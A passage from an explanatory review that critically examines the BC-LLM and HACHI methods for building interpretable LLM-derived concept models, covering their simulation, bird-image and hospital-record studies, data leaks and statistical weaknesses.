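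The first loss is also hard to reconcile with the reported results. It divides the kept concepts' total similarity to the image by that of all other classes' concepts, then subtracts the result from 1. Li and Huai report keeping this loss within the limit of 0.7. The bird collection has 200 species, so if each has about the same number of concepts, the kept ones would have to be, on average, some 60 times as similar to the image as the others. The formula they used probably differs from the one they printed.

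A finished BC-LLM model uses only a few questions, so an easier check is to have a clinician answer them for a hundred notes and compare the answers with the LLM's. This gives an error rate for each concept, although BC-LLM has no step for updating the posterior with these error rates.

### A test with known concepts

To find out whether BC-LLM recovers the right concepts, Feng and colleagues needed data for which they knew the answer. They took real notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and simulated the outcome from five social factors:

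log-odds of Y = 1: 4 × unemployed + 4 × retired + 4 × alcohol − 4 × smoking + 5 × recreational drugs

Each factor is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. Alcohol use, smoking and drug use count whether current or past. The researchers trained models with K = 6 on 100, 200, 400 and 800 notes and tested them on 500 other notes. They compared BC-LLM with two main baselines. In LLM+CBM, an LLM proposes all the concepts once from the keyphrases. In Boosting LLM+CBM, the LLM adds concepts one at a time, based on a few badly predicted cases, and can't revise them later.

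BC-LLM predicted better than both baselines and recovered more of the true concepts. With 400 training notes, it did as well as a model that was given the five true concepts. Its lead over the baselines grew with more data, and its posterior was more concentrated on the true concepts with 800 notes than with 100.

This is good evidence that the search works under very favourable conditions. The labels came from a logistic regression on yes/no concepts, the same class of model that BC-LLM fits. The weights were also very large. By the printed formula, which has no intercept, a patient with none of the five factors has a 50% chance of Y = 1, one whose only factor is being retired has a 98% chance, and one whose only factor is smoking has a 2% chance. Few real medical outcomes depend so strongly on single facts. The models' input was also limited to the chief complaint and the social history,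 where doctors usually record smoking, alcohol, drugs and work.

The definition of a match was loose. A learned concept counted as correct if its answers had a correlation above 0.5, in absolute value, with those of a true concept. Suppose half of all patients have smoked at some time and half of those still smoke. "Has ever smoked" and "smokes now" then have a correlation of 0.58, so either would count as a match for the other. Feng and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found that the pairs were always closely related. But a rule that accepts closely related concepts can't show whether BC-LLM finds the right refinement of a concept, which was one reason to search instead of using a fixed pool.

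Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) use a stricter test in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. They built 200 artificial cover letters with 18 planted traits, such as years of experience, and chose 16 of those traits as targets. Under their strictest measure, a discovered feature matches a target only if it correlates with the trait and has a name with a similar meaning. They made the traits nearly uncorrelated, so a feature that tracks one is unlikely to match another by accident.

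The MIMIC-IV simulation could also have tested whether the shares are calibrated. With many simulated datasets, one could collect all the concepts with a share of about 60% and check whether about 60% of them match a true concept. Feng and colleagues drew only four random samples for each training size, which is too few for this check, and their measures of recovery don't measure calibration.

### Birds, familiar and unfamiliar

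The second test used photographs from 37 families of birds, with a separate model for each family to tell its species apart. The LLM was GPT-4o-mini, and its prompts hid what the labels meant. Half the photographs, about 30 per species, were used for training.

BC-LLM had an average accuracy of 0.680, compared with 0.640 for LLM+CBM and 0.658 for a CBM that used human-written concepts. A ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, had 0.664, but it was a fairly weak black-box model because the researchers tuned only its last layer. BC-LLM did slightly better than the ResNet50 with at most ten readable concepts in each of the sets it averages.

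The confidence intervals overlap, so these averages don't establish a ranking or show that the methods are equally good. Some families are much harder than others, which widens every method's interval. Subtracting one method's accuracy from another's within each family would remove that variation, but Feng and colleagues don't report those differences.

An earlier version of the paper gives separate results for seven bird families. BC-LLM had a higher AUC than ResNet50 in five of them, the same AUC for albatrosses (0.837) and a slightly lower one for sparrows (0.803 against 0.812). Its lead was clearest for terns, at 0.817 against 0.714, where the intervals don't overlap. For buntings, LLM+CBM chose questions about whether the bird was sitting sideways or on a perch, and its AUC was only 0.629, against 0.932 for BC-LLM. BC-LLM gave questions about position and background less weight as the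 training data increased.

Feng and colleagues also repeated the bird test with Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the averages with their intervals. The Brier scores appear to be sums of squared errors over all species in a family, so an even guess among four species would score 0.75.

| | BC-LLM | LLM+CBM | Boosting LLM+CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 (0.593–0.736) | 0.583 (0.517–0.648) | 0.640 (0.568–0.712) |
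| AUC | 0.849 (0.811–0.888) | 0.771 (0.722–0.821) | 0.811 (0.769–0.852) |
| Brier score | 0.443 (0.367–0.519) | 0.507 (0.434–0.580) | 0.552 (0.455–0.649) |

BC-LLM again came first on every measure, and the intervals again overlap. Reassuringly, the order didn't depend on one company's LLM. But both LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may propose and annotate concepts better, which could help the baselines as much as BC-LLM.

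A model that expresses uncertainty well should also give uncertain predictions for inputs unlike its training data. The researchers tested this by giving the bunting models two photographs of a dog, one of them in a rainbow unicorn costume. LLM+CBM and Boosting LLM+CBM both classified the costumed dog as the most colourful bunting with a probability above 95%, while BC-LLM was much less certain. Averaging probably helps here, because different concept sets can lead to different predictions for a strange image, even if each prediction alone would be confident. The evidence is limited, since both photographs show the same dog.

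The larger comparison measured the entropy of the models' predictions, −Σ p log p, on bird species that were absent from training. Entropy is zero when a model assigns all the probability to one species and highest when it assigns every species the same probability. The black-box model, ResNet50, had an average entropy of 0.914, against 0.865 for BC-LLM, so its predictions were slightly less certain by this measure. High entropy on unseen species is useful only if entropy is lower on the species the model was trained on, since a model that always assigned every species the same probability would have the highest entropy.

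## How it has been used on hospital records

In the MIMIC-IV simulation, Feng and colleagues chose the true concepts themselves. They also tried BC-LLM on a real outcome, whether heart-failure patients returned to hospital after discharge.

### Predicting readmission for heart failure

A hospital's data science team already had a model that predicted readmission from tables of laboratory results and bedside measurements, with an AUC of 0.60. The team wanted to know whether the discharge summaries contained anything useful that was not in the tables. Feng and colleagues gave BC-LLM the existing model's predicted risk as a fixed input and had it search for four concepts to add (K = 4). GPT-4o, in a version approved for confidential patient data, read two sections of each summary, the history leading up to the stay and the account of the stay. The study used 1,000 patients for training and 500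 for testing.

| | AUC (95% interval) | Brier score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) | 0.14 (0.12–0.62) |
| LLM+CBM | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.29 (0.25–0.33) |
| Boosting LLM+CBM | 0.59 (0.52–0.66) | 0.14 (0.12–0.16) |
| Bag-of-words model | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.29 (0.25–0.34) |

The paper describes the revised model as substantially better than the tabular one, but the tabular model's AUC of 0.60 is well inside BC-LLM's interval. If both models scored the same 500 patients, an interval for the difference between their AUCs would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one. An AUC of 0.64 is also low.

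The text also reports a better Brier score for BC-LLM than for the other methods, but in the table it ties with Boosting LLM+CBM at 0.14. The upper end of BC-LLM's interval, 0.62, looks like a misprint, perhaps for 0.16. A score of 0.14 isn't impressive by itself, because if about 17% of the patients returned, a model that gave everyone a 17% risk would score the same. LLM+CBM scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving everyone a 50% risk, so its probabilities must be very inaccurate.

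A history of drug use appeared in the largest share of the concept sets (0.76), followed by a complex medical history (0.59), hypertension and heart failure with a weakly pumping heart (0.47 each), uncontrolled diabetes (0.41), and frequent admissions and scheduled follow-up appointments (0.29 each). Multiple medications and being stable at discharge had shares of 0.12 each, and substance dependence had 0.06. The figure for substance dependence is misleading on its own, because the concept overlaps with drug use, and at least 76% of the sets contain one or the other. "Complex medical history" is harder to defend, because almost any heart-failure patient could be said to have one and the example prompt bans vague questions.

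All ten shares are multiples of 1/17 after rounding, which suggests that they come from 17 stored sets, not the 20 mentioned in the paper's appendix. That would fit the settings, in which five passes over four concepts make 20 updates. Leaving out the four from the greedy first pass gives 16 sampled sets, and the set the sampler started from brings the total to 17. If there are 17 sets, the share of 0.06 for substance dependence represents one set, and so does the difference between 0.41 and 0.47.

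Four clinicians then rated the concepts for clinical relevance from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their list mixed the concepts from every method with the tabular model's top features, in random order and without labels. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1.

Despite the blinding, raters could probably tell which features came from the tabular model. Its features were also phrased as questions, but "What are the patient's lab results for Creatinine?" is easy to tell apart from a yes/no question about substance dependence. The comparison with LLM+CBM is fairer, although that method contributed only four concepts. The ratings also measure what looks relevant to a doctor, and an LLM trained on medical text will tend to propose what doctors already believe. A high rating is therefore better evidence that a concept makes sense than that it is correct.

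Once the clinicians knew which method had produced which concepts, they pointed out that information on substance dependence is common in notes but rare in tables. They also liked that some concepts suggested steps the hospital could take, such as making sure patients have follow-up appointments or choosing medication regimens that are easier to follow.

These measures may not reduce readmissions, because a concept can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose half of the patients have stable housing and a 10% risk of readmission, the other half lack stable housing and have a 30% risk, and appointments don't change anyone's risk. If staff book appointments for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, patients with an appointment have a 14% risk and patients without one have a 26% risk. BC-LLM would be right to use the appointment question for prediction, but booking appointments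 for everyone wouldn't prevent any readmissions. To find out whether appointments help, the hospital would need a trial, or at least an analysis that accounts for why some patients get appointments and others don't.

### HACHI: adding clinicians to the search

The five researchers who developed BC-LLM worked with four colleagues to create HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), a method for building clinical models. They posted the paper in January 2026 and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* that June. HACHI searches for concepts with a simplified version of BC-LLM. It still uses an LLM to propose questions from keyphrases and replaces one concept at a time, but it does not use Bayesian sampling. Instead, it fits a model with each candidate on training data and replaces the existing concept with the best candidate if doing so gives a higher AUC on validation data. Feng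 and colleagues report that this runs two to three times as fast as BC-LLM.

The tradeoff is that HACHI gives no posterior probabilities. Instead, it runs the search with several random seeds, and differences between the resulting models give a rough idea of which concepts are uncertain.

The main addition is human review after each search. Clinicians and data scientists look at the concepts, the LLM's answers for individual patients and the cases the model got wrong. They can then rewrite the prompts, remove patients from the data or change how concepts are selected before the next search. The teams needed three or four rounds of one to two hours each. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), this could shorten a process that often takes months.

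### Brain injury in children

The first case study was about children who come to an emergency department after a blow to the head. A CT scan can find a brain injury, but its radiation carries a small risk of cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. The team took 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without one from the Oakland and San Francisco Mission Bay campuses of the same children's hospital. To keep scan results out of the data, they used only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes, and triage and nursing notes timestamped before the scan. They then ran four rounds with five concepts each.

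| Round | Concepts and weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions a coma score (1.23), seizure-free (1.10) | 0.92, or 0.88 on cleaned data |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal coma score and at least two years old (1.50), seizures (1.04), altered mental state (0.82), cranial nerves working normally (−0.65) | 0.90 |
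| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), bruise at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness (1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08), walking with a normal gait (−0.22) | 0.91 |

The AUC of 0.92 in Round 1 was inflated by a data leak. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from the CT scan, so a model meant to help them decide whether to order the scan can't use its results. The team traced the leak to two sources. Half of the affected patients had come from another emergency department, where they had already had a diagnosis or a scan. For others, the notes mentioned scan results despite the timestamp filter, because of how staff at the hospital write notes. For example, a doctor might open a note before the scan and finish it afterwards. Removing these patients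 left 304 of the 400 cases, and the same model had an AUC of 0.88 on the cleaned data.

Another concept in Round 1 was whether the note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how alert a patient is. This concept was about the note instead of the child. Doctors may well record the score more often when they are worried, so the mention alone predicts injury. For Round 2, the team required questions to begin "Does the note mention the patient having...".

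That didn't fully solve the problem. The Round 2 model gave a weight of 1.50 to a normal coma score in children aged two or over, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by about 4.5 when it should lower them. A plausible explanation is that a note can mention a normal score only if somebody thought it worth recording, so the new wording still reflected the doctor's concern. In Round 3, the search could select a concept only if its weight had the sign the LLM predicted from medical knowledge. This made the model more believable, but the rule would also reject a real risk factor that is surprising, and it removes a warning that the data may be flawed.

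The team then compared the campuses and found an AUC of 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three quarters of the patients, and loss of consciousness separated the injured children well there but not at Mission Bay. In Round 4, the team weighted the two campuses equally. The AUC stayed at 0.93 in Oakland and rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay. In the January preprint, Feng and colleagues reported a Mission Bay AUC of 0.80 for a model with the same concepts and weights.

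One of the final five concepts, whether the note mentions head trauma, has little effect on the predictions. About 95% of the notes mention it, and the concept's weight of 0.08 multiplies the odds by only 1.08. The remaining notes describe children with a suspected but unwitnessed injury.

On the cleaned data, the review rounds raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. Part of this gain may come from training on clean data, since the Round 1 model had learned to rely on the leak. The team also used the held-out results after each round to decide what to change, so the final figures may slightly overstate the model's performance.

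The usual tool for this decision is the PECARN rule, which had an AUC of 0.75 when an LLM applied it to the same notes. AUC is a harsh measure for PECARN. At the reported cut-off, it correctly flagged 94% of the injured children (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 56% of the others (its specificity). The average of these figures is 75%, which is exactly the AUC of a test that only sorts patients into two groups. A comparison at similar sensitivity is fairer:

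| | Sensitivity | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 4 | 0.91 | 0.81 (0.55–0.88) |
| PECARN | 0.94 | 0.56 (0.00–0.61) |
| One-time list of risk factors | 0.91 | 0.64 (0.00–0.88) |

Among 1,000 children without a brain injury, HACHI's model would flag about 190 and PECARN about 440. But HACHI's model would miss nine in every 100 injured children, compared with six for PECARN, whose designers most wanted to avoid missing injuries. They designed PECARN to rule out clinically important injuries, whereas this study counted any diagnosis of traumatic brain injury.

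The model in the last row of the table had an AUC of 0.85. It was built from risk factors that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching the medical literature, listed once without revision. In the preprint, a version that also included features once considered for PECARN reached 0.88, so repeated review might improve AUC by as little as 0.03 over a good initial list.

### Why held-out data can't catch a leak

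BC-LLM's accept/reject step would not have stopped the brain-bleed concept. It tests whether a concept predicts the labels of held-out patients, and those patients' notes contain the same leak. If the concept raised the average log-likelihood by 0.02 per child, it would add 7 to the total log-likelihood over 350 held-out children. The likelihood ratio would then be e⁷, or about 1,100, and the single-candidate update would always accept the concept.

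More data would make this worse, because the ratio grows with every additional child. The convergence theorem does not protect against the leak either, because its "best" concept set is the one that predicts best in a population with the same leak. BC-LLM could therefore give a leaking concept a posterior share of 100%, and runs with different seeds would do the same. The danger is real, because the brain-bleed concept in HACHI's first round had already passed a test on validation data.

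The team caught the leak because it could read the concept and knew when doctors learn of a brain bleed. With a black-box model, it would have seen an AUC of 0.92 and might not have suspected a problem. This is a strong practical argument for concept bottleneck models, but some leaks are harder to recognise. For example, whether a child arrived from another hospital would partly reveal an existing diagnosis in these data, even though it looks like a reasonable measure of severity. For each concept, a reviewer needs to check whether the fact would already be known at the moment of prediction.

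The readmission study is less exposed to this problem, because doctors normally write a discharge summary before the patient can return. The study could still have picked up concepts that reflect how doctors write.

### Kidney injury after surgery

In the second case study, a model with ten concepts predicted whether patients would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. The injury was defined by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The data were anaesthetists' notes, written before the operation, on 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't.

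| | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, Round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, Round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal model | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| One-time list of 30 risk factors | 0.70 | 0.67 |

HACHI's first model did worse than the Kheterpal model, an established risk score for these operations, because the default prompts covered only the patient. The type of surgery often matters more, and the AUC rose by 0.10 once the team prompted the LLM for concepts about it. New concepts included exploratory abdominal surgery, which raised the predicted risk, and minimally invasive surgery, which lowered it.

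The same thing could easily happen in BC-LLM. Its search is open-ended in principle, but the LLM gets its hints from the keyphrases, and the prompt that extracts them determines what they cover. If that prompt omits a whole category, the sampler may use all its updates choosing among the wrong kinds of concept, and the posterior shares will not show that the category is missing.

For Round 3, the clinicians wanted questions that two doctors would answer the same way. For example, "high-risk surgery" became major or high-risk surgery, "e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500 mL". Feng and colleagues suggest that more precise questions also improved the predictions, but performance rose only in the earlier period (0.70 to 0.73) and fell slightly in the later one (0.77 to 0.76). Precise wording is still useful, because a hospital can't use a score that depends on who fills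 it in.

The later period is the better test because its patients had their operations after everyone in the original dataset. In the earlier period, the model's specificity was only 0.31 at a sensitivity of 0.92, so it would flag 69% of the patients who would not have kidney problems.

### From old records to new patients

Both case studies are retrospective, meaning the teams built and tested the models on records of past patients. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may not show how a model performs in daily use, and call for prospective testing and usability studies. All the data and the people reviewing the models came from a single academic medical centre. Another team might have found different problems and ended up with different concepts.

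The predicted risks also need correcting before anyone uses them. Half of the patients in the kidney study had the injury, but the usual rate after surgery is 2% to 25%. If the true rate is 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 10%. A missing correction would not show up in the AUC.

The plan to have clinicians answer the questions during a visit creates a less obvious problem, because the model's weights come from an LLM's answers about what a note mentions. Only 56% of the notes in the brain-injury study mention a normal gait, but a doctor who has to answer the question will check every child who can walk. Many children whose answer was "no" in the training data would then get a "yes", and the model would estimate a lower risk for them than it did in the tests.

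Clinicians and LLMs can also read the same records differently. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams who wanted to extract facts from patient notes. The clinicians knew where to look and how to interpret what they found, but in 12 of 14 tasks they had trouble getting an LLM to do the same. Some of the difficulty was in judging which notes to trust, when events had happened and how to combine several sources. Many of these tasks were harder than answering a yes/no question about one short note, so the results don't give an error rate for HACHI or BC-LLM. But a question such as "Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes?" can require similar judgements.

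UCSF reported in June 2026 that the researchers plan to test HACHI's models in real clinical settings. If clinicians will answer the questions in practice, those tests should use their answers too.
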